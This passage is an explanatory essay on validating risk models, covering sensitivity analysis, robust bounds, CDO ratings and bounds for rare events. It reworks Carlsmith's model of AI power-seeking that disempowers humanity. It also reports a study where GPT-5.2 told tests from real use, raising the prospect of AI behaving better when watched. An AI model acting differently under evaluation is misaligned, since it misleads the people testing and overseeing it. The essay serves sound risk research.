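A risk simulation produces probabilities instead of a single output, so its discrepancy is defined slightly differently. Plumlee and Lam (2017), in *An Uncertainty Quantification Method for Inexact Simulation Models*, divide the real probability of each outcome by the simulated one. In the attack example, this ratio is 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 for success and 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, for failure. They estimate these ratios where real data exist and assume that similar conditions have similar ratios. This can improve a forecast, but a ratio of 2 could result from an error in the structure or in the inputs. Plumlee and Lam also note that research on input uncertainty in simulations generally assumes that the structure is right.

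### Running the model again with the inputs that occurred

*Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* (O'Hagan, 2004) points out that a model's outputs will differ from reality even when its inputs are correct, because no model is perfect. A reviewer can therefore test the model's structure by waiting until the true inputs are known, running the model with them, and seeing how much error remains. Banks use a related idea in their profit-and-loss attribution test, which checks a trading desk's risk model against market movements that have already happened.

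Suppose a security agency tests a random sample of attackers on all four steps, including steps they would not have reached in a real attack. If the average pass rates are 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the model again predicts 50 successes, and the shortfall of 50 must come from the model's structure or from a mistake in the computation. If the rate at step two is instead 0.8, the model predicts 100, and the original input was wrong.

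The test works only if the reviewer measures the inputs separately from the outcome. Suppose skill is mixed, and the reviewer takes the pass rates from ordinary records of the year's attacks. Of 1,000 attackers, 500 got in, 232 of those gained administrator rights, 148 of those stayed undetected, and 99 of those locked the files. Multiplying the four pass rates gives

500/1,000 × 232/500 × 148/232 × 99/148 = 99/1,000.

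The intermediate numbers cancel, so the model reproduces the right total whether or not skill varies. It would do so for any set of records, so the perfect match is no evidence that the structure is right.

Some inputs can never be observed. Once criminals have AI, nobody can observe how many attacks they would have made without it in the same year, so a reviewer cannot rerun an estimate of uplift with the true baseline. A single observed value is also weak evidence about whether a whole distribution was right. If the model builder put the chance at step two between 0.1 and 0.7, and it turns out to be 0.6, the range may still have been too wide or too narrow.

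### Crossing rival structures with rival inputs

When two teams reach different estimates, a reviewer can run each team's structure with the other team's inputs. Suppose one team assumes independent steps and an average chance of 0.4 at step two, while the other assumes mixed skill and an average of 0.6. The four combinations give the following numbers of successes.

| | Step two averages 0.4 | Step two averages 0.6 |
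|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 50 | 75 |
| Mixed skill | 99 | 149 |

The teams disagree by 99 successes. Changing the input accounts for 25 of them if the reviewer does it first, but 50 if the reviewer changes the structure first. The number of successes attributed to the inputs therefore depends on the order of the changes. The order doesn't matter here when the effects are expressed as ratios, because changing the input multiplies the result by 1.5 and changing the structure roughly doubles it in either order. A reviewer should report all four results so that readers can see both effects.

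The comparison works only if an input means the same thing in both structures and each structure can accept the other's values. The second condition fails even in the simple example if one team sets the average chance at step two to 0.8. With mixed skill, the skilled attackers' chance would be 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, which is impossible. The reviewer would also have to change the spread of skill, so the comparison would no longer isolate one input.

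The table also does not show which team is right. Determining that requires data on outcomes or intermediate steps. If both teams have overlooked attackers who buy administrator rights from an insider, all four results will be too low, and close agreement between them would be falsely reassuring.

### Placing the error inside the model

A single discrepancy term at the end of a model does not show where the error is. *When is a model good enough?* (Strong and Oakley, 2014) instead divides the model into smaller functions and attaches a discrepancy term to each. Each term is the difference between what that part of the model calculates and the true value of the intermediate quantity.

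In the attack model, the first part could calculate how many attackers gain administrator rights, and the second how many of those lock the files. The original model predicts that 200 attackers gain administrator rights. If the attackers' skill is mixed, the true number is 232, so the first part's discrepancy is 32. The second part multiplies 232 by 0.25 and predicts 58 successes, but the true number is 99, so its discrepancy is 41. If the fault is instead the probability at step two, the first part's discrepancy is 200 and the second part's is zero.

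The reviewer now knows which half of the model to examine, but still has to decide whether an error of 200 in the first half comes from a wrong input or a wrong structure. This is the original problem on a smaller scale, and it may be easier because fewer things can be wrong. When there are no data on the intermediate quantity, experts have to judge how large the discrepancy might be. Their estimates are likely to be crude, so they should use wide distributions. They also have to consider whether errors in different parts of the model are correlated, as they are here because skill affects every step.

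Strong and Oakley then estimate how much a decision maker would gain by learning the discrepancies. Suppose a defence programme costs $120 million a year and would prevent every loss. Experts think the original model, which gives a loss of $100 million, is as likely to be right as a model with mixed skill, which gives a loss of about $200 million. The expected loss is about $150 million, so the government should buy the programme. If it knew which model was right, it would accept the $100 million loss in one case and pay $120 million for the programme in the other, for an average cost of $110 million. Knowing which model is right is therefore worth $10 million a year. If the programme cost $250 million, the government would refuse it in either case, so a better model would be worth nothing for this decision.

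Strong and Oakley interpret this figure loosely as an upper limit on the value of improving the model, and illustrate the method with a health economics model. The limit depends on the experts' distributions for the discrepancies. If none of the experts has considered an insider who sells administrator rights, those distributions will probably be too narrow, and the value of improving the model will look too small.

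### When the boundary is a choice

If skill is mixed, two different corrections to the model reproduce the year's data perfectly. Someone could keep the simple chain of four steps and replace the original chances with the pass rates in the mixed-skill column: 0.50, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.67. This corrected model gives 99 successes, and its builder would say that the original model had three input errors. Someone else could add a node for skill and say that the original model had one structural error.

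The choice matters once conditions change. Suppose a new AI tool lets every attacker get into the network and changes nothing else. In the chain with corrected inputs, successes double from 99 to about 199. But if skill is mixed, the break-in no longer filters out unskilled attackers, so those who reach the later steps are less skilled on average. The true number of successes rises only to 148. The chain overstates the uplift by a factor of two, even though all its inputs were right before the tool appeared.

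The discrepancy depends on such choices. The *Discussion* in the guide to mogp-emulator, a statistical software package, describes the discrepancy as a useful way to represent a complicated difference between model and reality, with no true value of its own. A reviewer who reports a structural error should therefore state which quantities were held fixed as inputs and what change in the world the model needs to predict.

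### One AI risk model, reworked twice

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a model of how advanced AI could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones: (1) developers become able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically; (2) they have strong incentives to do so; (3) systems that reliably do what people intend are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones; (4) some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause great damage; (5) this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has lost control; and (6) the outcome is an existential catastrophe. The result was about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to about 10%.

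A health economist has since reworked this model in two essays. The first, from 2022, keeps the six steps but treats uncertainty about their probabilities differently. The economist surveyed 42 readers of online forums about AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents answered questions about catastrophe from AI outside human control, on the assumption that someone builds advanced AI. In each of 5,000 runs, the simulation picked a random respondent's answer separately for each step and multiplied the six answers.

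The essay's headline estimate is 1.6%, far below the 18.7% the economist got by averaging the answers to each question and multiplying the averages. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%. When readers questioned the method in the comments, the economist recalculated the result in other ways.

| How the answers were combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each step from a random respondent | 9.65% | 1.6% |
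| All six steps from the same respondent | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. When several estimates are combined, the geometric mean of their odds gives very low estimates much more influence than the arithmetic mean of their probabilities does. For estimates of 1% and 50%, the arithmetic mean is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

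One commenter argued that the geometric mean is reasonable for combining people's forecasts, but wrong for averaging over ways the world might be. Suppose you win a bet if two coins land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so you should bet as if it were 25%. The geometric mean of the odds would give about 9%. The economist replied that neither average can replace the full distribution, and expressed only a weak preference for the geometric mean.

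The commenter's argument is convincing for anyone who needs one probability to act on. When a simulation draws independent inputs, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Another reader pointed this out, and the economist confirmed that multiplying the arithmetic means of the six steps gives 9.74%, close to the simulation's 9.65%. The simulation showed how widely the risk might vary, but it did not lower the expected risk. The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% came from changing the kind of average.

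Commenters also found a structural assumption in what looked like an analysis of inputs. The simulation drew each step's probability from a different respondent, so it treated a person's six answers as unrelated. One commenter imagined a person who puts every step at 10% and another who puts every step at 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation mixes their answers step by step, the average is only 2.6%. The economist argued that the correlations in the survey were modest, but keeping each respondent's answers together raised the arithmetic mean from 9.65% to 17.3%, though missing answers account for a small part of the gap. SaferAI avoids this problem by using one expert per run.

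The inputs also affected the result. When the economist dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, at a reader's suggestion, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on a few extreme answers, which makes it a weak basis for a decision.

Several commenters objected to the six-step structure itself, which assumes that catastrophe happens only if every step goes badly. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that catastrophe is the default, and that several things must go right to prevent it. With six steps at a 50% chance each, the risk is 1.6% if all must go badly to cause a catastrophe, but 98.4% if all must go right to prevent one. The economist merged some of Carlsmith's steps, leaving four, and the geometric mean hardly changed. But that test still assumed that every step must go badly, so it does not answer the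 objection.

### Adding time to the model

The economist's later essay changes the structure. In Carlsmith's model, the order of events outside the six steps makes no difference. The new model is a race between a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, some other catastrophe, and a complete solution to the problem of making AI do what people intend, and whichever comes first rules out the others. The economist fixed the probability of each step at its survey average and drew only the dates at random, so that uncertainty about the steps could not account for any change in the result. The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

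The fall comes from disagreement about dates. The respondents' median date for a solution was 2060, a few years after their median date for a catastrophe, so in a model that used only the medians, the solution would always arrive too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first. Inventing AI later also leaves more time to find a solution, and moving the invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. Part of the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% is less encouraging, because in some runs another catastrophe happened before the one caused by AI.

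The difference of 3.1 percentage points only partly measures structural error. The new structure requires dates for a solution and rates for other catastrophes, and Carlsmith's model takes neither as an input. A reviewer therefore cannot run the old structure with the new inputs to complete a two-by-two comparison. The new structure may also count the effect of a solution twice. Some respondents may have given a low probability of catastrophe because they expected researchers to find a solution in time. If so, the race subtracts the effect of that solution again.

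The only objection in the comments on this essay was that the economist had counted a permanent totalitarian government as an "s-risk", a term that usually refers to suffering on a vast scale. The economist accepted the correction. In the essay, the economist also concedes more important weaknesses. The essay treats the solution as a single event, although progress may come in stages, and it assumes that time is the main obstacle, when money or expertise might matter more. The economist does not claim that the new model is better than Carlsmith's for every purpose.

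In a separate workshop on Carlsmith's model, several participants wanted to split the third step into the likelihood that someone builds an unsafe system and the difficulty of building a safe one. A respondent who considered only one of these would have estimated something other than the probability used in the model. This counts as an input error if the reviewer corrects the answer, and as a structural error if the reviewer corrects the step.

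### How small can a credible estimate be?

All of these estimates assume that the model behind them is sound. The formula from Ord and colleagues, which allows for a flawed argument, puts a floor under the total probability:

P(X) ≥ P(X given not A) × P(not A).

However small the model's own estimate is, the total risk can't be lower than the chance that the argument is seriously flawed multiplied by the risk if it is. Suppose a reviewer accepts the economist's 1.6% if the argument is sound, but sees a 10% chance that it is seriously flawed and would put the risk at 20% in that case. The floor is 2%, already higher than the economist's estimate, and the total is 0.9 × 1.6% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.4%. To support a total below 0.1% with the same 20%, the chance of a serious flaw would have to be less than one in 200. That is hard to defend for a model whose readers quickly found disputed assumptions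 about averaging, independence and the choice of steps.

The reviewer has to judge both numbers in the floor without relying on the model, since the question is what to believe if the model is wrong. A second argument can lower the floor if it is unlikely to share the first one's flaws. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%, and the floor drops from 2% to 0.2%. The economist's two models would lower it much less, because they share most of Carlsmith's steps and rely on the same 42 people.

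## How far can the result move if the inputs are wrong?

A reviewer who doesn't know the true probabilities can still change the inputs and see how much the result moves. The methods for doing this differ in how much of the model builder's work the reviewer accepts, from all the data and input distributions to only a range or an average. The less the reviewer assumes, the wider the range of results they have to consider.

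### Splitting the variance of the result

Lam and Qian (2018), in *Subsampling to Enhance Efficiency in Input Uncertainty Quantification*, separate the effect of uncertain inputs from that of too few runs by writing the variance of a simulated average as

Var(simulated average) = *σ*²(input) + *σ*²(simulation).

The input variance measures how much the model's exact average would change if the builder had collected a different data sample of the same size. The simulation variance is the variance of a single run divided by the number of runs.

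Suppose the 0.4 chance of gaining administrator rights again comes from 200 records with 80 successes, and the other inputs are known exactly. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 0.035. Each extra 0.01 adds $2.5 million to the average yearly loss, so uncertainty in the input gives that average a standard deviation of about $8.7 million, or a variance of 75. With the inputs fixed, a single year's loss has a variance of 190, so an average over ten simulated years has a simulation variance of 19 and a total standard deviation of $9.7 million. With a thousand years, the total falls to $8.7 million. Simulating more years would barely reduce it further, but four times as many records would roughly halve it.

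In larger models, nobody can work out the input variance by hand. Analysts commonly estimate it with a bootstrap, which reuses the existing data to imitate the collection of new samples:

1. Draw 200 records at random from the 200, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Calculate the share of successes.
2. Run the model *R* times with that share and average the results.
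3. Repeat both steps *B* times and calculate the variance of the *B* averages.
4. Subtract the variance between runs that used the same share, divided by *R*.

The subtraction is necessary because the averages also differ by chance. With ten runs per sample, the variance of the averages would be about 94, of which 19 is simulation noise. To find one input's contribution, the analyst resamples only that input's data.

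The bootstrap can require a lot of computing, because the input variance shrinks as the data grow and becomes harder to detect among the noise. Lam and Qian propose resampling fewer records than the builder has. Resampling 50 records at a time instead of 200 makes the input variance about four times as large and easier to measure. The analyst then divides the measured variance by four.

The split helps a reviewer decide what to ask for. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (Xie, Nelson and Barton, 2020) uses one to show whether additional runs alone would make an estimate much more precise. The paper's analysis leaves out errors of abstraction, and its method cannot detect data from the wrong population. In the earlier example of evidence from small firms, the true average loss of $50 million is almost six standard deviations below the estimate, but the bootstrap would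 still give a standard deviation of $8.7 million. The choice of curve can cause a similar problem. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Stochastic Simulation* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2019) points out that if the analyst fits a family of distributions that cannot match the real one, some error remains no matter how much data the analyst collects.

An input that comes from an expert has no records to resample, so the analyst can draw values from the expert's distribution in a two-level simulation. If the expert's range for the chance at step two is 0.1 to 0.7, uncertainty about that chance accounts for about 91% of the variance in a single year's loss. An overconfident expert would give too narrow a range, which would make that percentage smaller.

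### Ranking inputs by their influence

When several inputs are uncertain, a reviewer with limited time needs to know which to examine first. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' proposed indices that divide the variance of the result among the inputs. For a result *Y* and an input *X*, the first-order Sobol' index is

*S* = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*).

To calculate the index, the analyst fixes *X* at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of *X*. The index is the variance of these averages as a share of the result's total variance. It is also the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of *X*.

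Suppose the probability of step two lies between 0.1 and 0.7 and that of step four, locking the files, lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with all values in each range equally likely. Step two then accounts for 92% of the variance in the long-run average loss and step four for 7%. The remaining 1% comes from their interaction, since changing one probability affects the loss more when the other is high. Step two's total-effect index, which includes this interaction, is 93%.

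Variance doesn't fully measure an input's influence, because an input can change the shape of the result's distribution without moving its average. Suppose the groups either work separately or all buy the same attack software, with equal probability. If they work separately, the yearly loss is equally likely to be anywhere from $90 million to $110 million. If they share software, they succeed or fail together, and the loss is anywhere from $50 million to $150 million. The average is $100 million in both cases, so the first-order Sobol' index for shared software is zero, even though losses above $110 million are possible only if the groups share it.

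Emanuele Borgonovo's index, which SaferAI uses for its cyberattack models, compares whole distributions. If *f*(*y*) is the density of the result and *f*(*y* | *X*) is its density once *X* is known, the index is

*δ* = ½ E[ ∫ |*f*(*y*) − *f*(*y* | *X*)| d*y* ].

The integral is the area between the two curves, and the expectation averages it over the possible values of *X*. The index is 0 if knowing *X* would not change the distribution of the result, and it cannot exceed 1. For the shared software, the index is 0.4.

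Both indices take the supplied distributions as given, which is a serious weakness in an audit. Suppose the builder had been overconfident and put step two between 0.38 and 0.42. Step two's Sobol' index would drop from 92% to 6%, and step four's would rise from 7% to 94%. The attackers would be the same, but a reviewer who followed the ranking would now focus on step four. Borgonovo's index has the same problem, because both of its densities depend on the builder's ranges. An input that the builder wrongly treated as almost certain will look unimportant, so a reviewer should question narrow ranges before relying on any ranking.

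### Changing the distributions themselves

A perturbed-law index measures how much a result changes when the analyst alters an input distribution, for example by raising its average by a set amount while changing its shape as little as possible. In the attack model with only step two uncertain, the long-run average loss is at least $150 million if the chance at step two is at least 0.6. If all values from 0.1 to 0.7 are equally likely, the probability that the average loss is that high is 17%. If the analyst raises the average chance from 0.4 to 0.45, the flat distribution slopes upwards, making values near 0.7 about 2.8 times as likely as values near 0.1, and the probability rises to 24%. The index is the proportional increase, which is 47% when calculated from the unrounded probabilities.

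Making "as little as possible" precise requires a measure of distance between distributions, usually relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a supplied distribution *P*₀ and an alternative *P*, it is the average of log(*P*/*P*₀), calculated as if *P* were true. It is zero if the two are identical, and about 0.042 for the flat and sloping distributions above.

Instead of choosing a particular change, a reviewer can set a limit on relative entropy and find the worst result that any distribution within the limit would give. Glasserman and Xu (2014) developed this approach for financial risk, where model error is especially costly because investors use the same models to choose their portfolios. An investor who picks whatever looks safest will tend to pick assets whose risk the model understates. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derives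 the solution for a single uncertain quantity *X*. If *h*(*x*) is the harm when *X* = *x*, the worst distribution is

*P**(*x*) = *P*₀(*x*) *e*^(*βh*(*x*)) / E₀[*e*^(*βh*(*X*))],

where E₀ is the average under the supplied distribution. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Every value keeps some of its original probability, but values that lead to more harm gain at the expense of the others. The number *β* controls the strength of the tilt, and the analyst raises it until the relative entropy reaches the limit *η*. The analyst can often do this by reweighting the results of a simulation already run, without running the model again.

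With a limit of 0.042, the worst distribution for the average loss has the same upward slope as before and raises the average loss from $100 million to $112.5 million. If the reviewer cares instead about the probability that the long-run average is at least $150 million, the worst distribution adds weight only to values above 0.6 and raises that probability to 28%.

For small limits, Lam shows that the worst average is approximately

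E₀[*h*] + √(2*η* Var₀(*h*)).

Even a small departure from the supplied distribution can matter, because the largest possible error grows approximately with the square root of the limit on that departure. A limit one hundred times smaller still allows an error one tenth as large. Lam extends the approximation to models that draw repeatedly from the same uncertain distribution, where finding the exact worst case is much harder.

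The main difficulty is choosing *η*. If the input varies from case to case, as the damage per attack does, data can guide the choice. An alternative at a distance of 0.042 would typically require about 70 recorded attacks before the data favoured it by 20 to 1, so a builder with only 30 records could hardly rule it out. But the distribution for step two describes the builder's belief about a single unknown value. The builder can't draw repeated observations from a belief, so must choose *η* by judgement.

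The method also never gives probability to values that the supplied distribution excludes, so if that distribution stops at 0.7 and the true chance is 0.8, no limit is large enough to include the truth. Lam assumes that very large values of *h* are rare enough for the average of *e*^(*βh*) to be finite when *β* is small. This assumption fails for some common heavy-tailed models of damage, including the lognormal distribution. The worst average is then infinite for any limit above zero, because moving a tiny amount of probability far enough into the tail can add unlimited harm. An analyst can use another measure of distance, and *Non-Parametric Robust Model Risk Measurement with Path-Dependent Loss Functions* (2019) extends Glasserman and Xu's approach to a broad family of them.

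### Keeping only the bounds

A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of curves that bound the probability of a value at or below each point. The analyst draws the curves without needing a supplied distribution to start from, and accepts every distribution that fits between them. For example, an expert might say only that there is a 20% to 60% probability that the chance at step two is below 0.3. The simulation then gives a range for each probability instead of a single figure.

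The table shows how much of the 17% in the attack model came from assuming that all values between 0.1 and 0.7 are equally likely.

| What the reviewer accepts about step two | Probability that the long-run average loss is at least $150 million |
|---|---|
| All values from 0.1 to 0.7 equally likely | 17% |
| Any distribution within a relative entropy of 0.042 of that one | 7% to 28% |
| Only the range and the average of 0.4 | 0% to 60% |
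| Only the range | 0% to 100% |

The 60% comes from a distribution with a 60% probability of 0.6 and a 40% probability of 0.1, which also averages 0.4. This distribution is consistent with the range and average an expert gave, but the model builder ruled it out by choosing a flat curve.

Kutej and Rass found that risk management still mostly uses ordinary probability distributions, and they treat p-boxes as a complement to common methods. One reason may be that p-boxes often give ranges too wide to base a decision on, though a wide range can accurately describe what the evidence supports.

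Fréchet bounds do the same for the dependence between steps. If several events have probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, and nothing is known about how they depend on each other, the probability that all of them happen satisfies

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *pₙ* − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *pₙ*).

The probabilities in the attack model, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, add up to 1.9, which is less than 3, so the lower bound is 0. The upper bound is 0.4. If each step keeps its overall probability but the steps need not be independent, there could be anywhere from 0 to 400 successes a year, and the yearly loss could be anywhere from zero to $800 million. The loss is zero if, for example, the attackers who can get into the network are exactly those who cannot stay undetected. It is $800 million if the 400 attackers who can gain administrator rights can also pass every other step.

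These bounds apply only if each input is a chance across all attackers. If the experts supplied chances conditional on all the earlier steps, the chance of completing every step is exactly the product, 0.05.

Modest knowledge about the attackers can narrow the range considerably. Suppose the reviewer assumes that passing earlier steps never makes an attacker less likely to pass the next, as one would expect if skill helps at every step. The success rate is then at least 0.05, and the loss is between $100 million and $800 million. The low end is the case where the steps are independent, so a builder who multiplies the steps' unconditional probabilities gets the most optimistic estimate in this range.

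Banks face a similar problem when a trading partner may become more likely to fail just as it owes them more. *Bounding Wrong-Way Risk in CVA Calculation* keeps the separate models of market and credit risk fixed and searches for the worst dependence between them. This worst case can be too pessimistic to be useful, so the method can also limit how far the dependence departs from a reference model, again measured by relative entropy. *Simulation Methods for Robust Risk Assessment and the Distorted Mix Approach* (2020) instead searches for the worst mixture of several patterns of dependence. Both restrictions give narrower ranges than the Fréchet bounds, but the reviewer then has to defend the reference model or the list of patterns.

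### Starting from the decision

A reviewer often needs to know only whether a plausible input error would change the decision, not the full range of possible results. They can find the smallest change in the inputs that would reverse the decision, then check whether the evidence rules it out.

Suppose again that a defence programme costs $120 million a year and would prevent every loss. With an estimated loss of $100 million, the government should refuse it. Any of these changes would raise the loss to $120 million:

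- The chance at step two is 0.48 instead of 0.4.
- All seven inputs (the number of groups, the attacks per group, the four chances and the damage) are just under 3% too low.
- Half the attackers are 18% better than average at every step, and the other half are 18% worse.

The 200 records are fairly strong evidence against a chance of 0.48. If that were the true chance, only between 1% and 2% of such samples would contain 80 successes or fewer. If there were only 50 records, with 20 successes, the corresponding figure would be about 16%, and the reviewer could not rule out the change. Both calculations assume that the recorded attacks resemble the ones the programme would prevent.

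The other two changes are much harder to exclude. Even with 200 records, the standard deviation for step two alone is about 9% of its value, so no one could show that all seven inputs are accurate to within 3%. The errors would all have to be in the same direction, but this could easily happen if all the estimates came from one team or one outdated survey. A reviewer who tested the inputs one at a time would miss this. The 200 records also can't rule out the difference in skill, because they describe only one step. The decision to refuse the programme is therefore poorly supported, even though its most closely studied input is sound.

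Sometimes the same approach gives a reassuring answer. If the programme cost $900 million, the government could refuse it without knowing how the steps depend on each other, because the loss cannot exceed $800 million if the separate inputs are right.

These methods identify the inputs for which an error would matter, but they can't show that an input is wrong. The indices, worst cases and tipping points are all calculated from the model and the supplied inputs, so they would be the same whether the true chance at step two were 0.2 or 0.6. The reviewer needs outside evidence to find out whether those inputs are wrong.

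### Small errors and AAA ratings

The market for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) collapsed in 2007 and 2008, after small errors in inputs of this kind had produced very large errors in the result. To create a CDO, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool, called tranches, which are ranked by priority of payment. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only when the others are worth nothing.

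Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010) uses an example of 100 mortgages, each with an independent 5% chance of default. A tranche that fails only if ten or more mortgages default has a 2.82% chance of failing, so it is safer than any of the mortgages. But if the true chance of default is 6%, the tranche's chance of failing is almost 8%. A bank could then pool 100 such tranches from separate sets of mortgages and sell a new tranche that fails only if ten or more of them fail. The new tranche's chance of failing is about 1 in 2,000 if each mortgage has a 5% chance of default, but about 1 in 4 if each has a 6% chance.

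*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reports a more realistic simulation, which used a simplified version of the industry's standard model. The simulation had 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years and paid back half its value if it defaulted. Defaults had a correlation of 0.20 within a pool and were uncorrelated across pools. The junior tranche of each pool absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool, the middle ("mezzanine") tranche absorbed losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche absorbed the rest. Coval and colleagues then combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a new pool and divided it at the same points, creating what the industry called a CDO-squared.

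With these inputs, the senior tranches of the original pools received the top rating, AAA. So did the mezzanine and senior tranches of the CDO-squared, although the underlying bonds were below investment grade. Coval and colleagues then changed the inputs.

| Change in the inputs | Mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared |
|---|---|
| Chance of default 7.5% instead of 5% | Rating falls from AAA to the BBB range, the lowest in investment grade |
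| Chance of default 10% instead of 5% | Half the expected payoff disappears, and the rating falls off the scale |
| Correlation within pools 0.60 instead of 0.20 | A quarter of the expected payoff disappears, and the rating falls to C |

The original senior tranches were much less sensitive. Doubling the chance of default reduced their expected payoff by only 0.01%, but they still lost their AAA rating. Assigning investment-grade ratings requires great precision because the yearly default rates for all ten ratings lie between 0.02% and 0.75%.

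The second round of pooling made the errors much worse. When the chance of default is 5%, the original mezzanine tranches lose less than 1% of their value on average. Because the 40 pools are uncorrelated, the loss on the combined pool stays close to that average and almost never reaches the 6% at which the new mezzanine tranche starts to lose money. When the chance of default is 10%, the original tranches lose between 8% and 9% on average. Pooling evens out bad luck in individual pools but can't correct an input that is wrong in all of them, so the combined loss stays close to this higher average, well inside the range from 6% to 12% that the new tranche has to absorb.

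Coval and colleagues chose their parameters to resemble common securities rather than to reproduce any particular market, but actual CDOs failed in much the same way. By 2006, 55% of CDOs by value were backed by other structured securities. Many of the underlying mortgages came from the same regions and years, so they were more likely to default together, and both default rates and recoveries were worse than expected. Of 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 later fell to junk status.

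Luo, Tang and Wang (2009), in *CDO (Mis)Pricing*, attribute part of the mispricing to the structure of the models and part to a lack of historical data. In their simulations, a model that allowed for a hidden common cause of defaults and had enough data would have given fewer securities a AAA rating.

A rating agency could have run Coval and colleagues' sensitivity tests before the crash, because they require only the model and its inputs. The tests would have shown that a AAA rating for a CDO-squared depended on knowing the chance of default to within a few percentage points. To find out whether its estimate of that chance was too low, the agency would have needed a long record of defaults on similar mortgages, but large-scale subprime lending was too recent to have one.

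## Can a probability be checked when the event is rare or has never happened?

Even a short record in which an event never happens is some evidence about its probability. Suppose the event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a reviewer can reject any *p* that would make such a clean record very unlikely. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

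*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 trials without the event, the bound is 0.99%, which supports a claim that the probability is below 1%. Supporting a claim of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without the event, and one in a million takes about three million.

A run of 300 trials without the event gives a bound on its probability but not an estimate, because it does little to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion. Such a run would occur about 74% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second.

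The result also depends on what counts as a trial and how reliably a trial reveals the event. If each trial is a year, four years without a certain kind of disaster only rule out yearly probabilities above about 53%. If the software that checks an AI system's answers detects only half of the harmful ones, 300 clean answers support an upper bound of 2% on the rate of harmful answers, instead of 1%.

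Tests of AI systems have a further problem, because a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and judge which came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. If a system that can tell the two apart behaves better when it thinks it is in a test, a clean test record is weak evidence about its behaviour with real users.

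### Loans that almost never default

Banks have the same problem with loans to governments and other very safe borrowers, which can go for years without a default. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) proposes using the upper bound itself as the estimate. In the paper's example, a bank has 100 loans in grade A, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, and none of them defaults in a year. The only other assumption is that the ranking is right, so a grade A loan is no riskier than a grade B or C loan. Under this assumption, grade A's default probability is highest when all three grades are equally risky, so all 800 loans count as evidence about grade A.

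| Grade | Loans that count as evidence | 95% bound if defaults are independent | 95% bound if defaults are correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (safest) | 800 | 0.37% | 1.31% |
| B | 700 | 0.43% | 1.45% |
| C | 300 | 0.99% | 2.78% |

The last column assumes a correlation of 12% between changes in the value of the borrowers' assets, the lowest figure that international banking rules used for companies. Correlation weakens the evidence because all the borrowers depend on the same economy, so a year without defaults may have been a good year for all of them. At the 95% level, 300 correlated loans give the same bound as about 106 independent ones.

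More years of data help far more than extra loans from the same year. If the bank sees no defaults in five years, the bound for grade C falls from 2.78% to 0.37%, assuming the link between one year's economy and another's fades quickly. Tests of an AI system are probably similar. A thousand more prompts of the same type share whatever makes that type easy for the system, so a tester may learn more from fewer prompts of a new type.

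The bound also depends on the confidence level. For grade A with independent defaults, it is 0.09% at 50% confidence and 0.86% at 99.9%. Pluto and Tasche favour moderate levels but leave the choice open, and suggest that supervisors might set one level for all banks. Tasche's *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) reports that banks and supervisors were still arguing about the level several years later. His alternative avoids the choice by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, then updating on the record. After *n* independent trials without a default, the average of the updated distribution is 1/(*n* + 2), or 0.33% for 300 loans.

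But this replaces one judgement with another. If a bank assumes that the probability is below 0.1%, with every value in that range equally likely, the same 300 loans give an average of about 0.05%. When there are no defaults, the result depends largely on the starting assumption.

Pluto and Tasche doubt that their bounds would add much to validation, because experts' estimates are usually well below them. If an expert puts the default probability for grade C at 0.1%, an upper bound of 0.99% is consistent with that estimate but barely supports it.

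### Measuring rare AI behaviour

A tester can repeat the same trial on an AI system thousands of times, which a bank cannot do with a loan. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small language models whose developers had trained them to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness.

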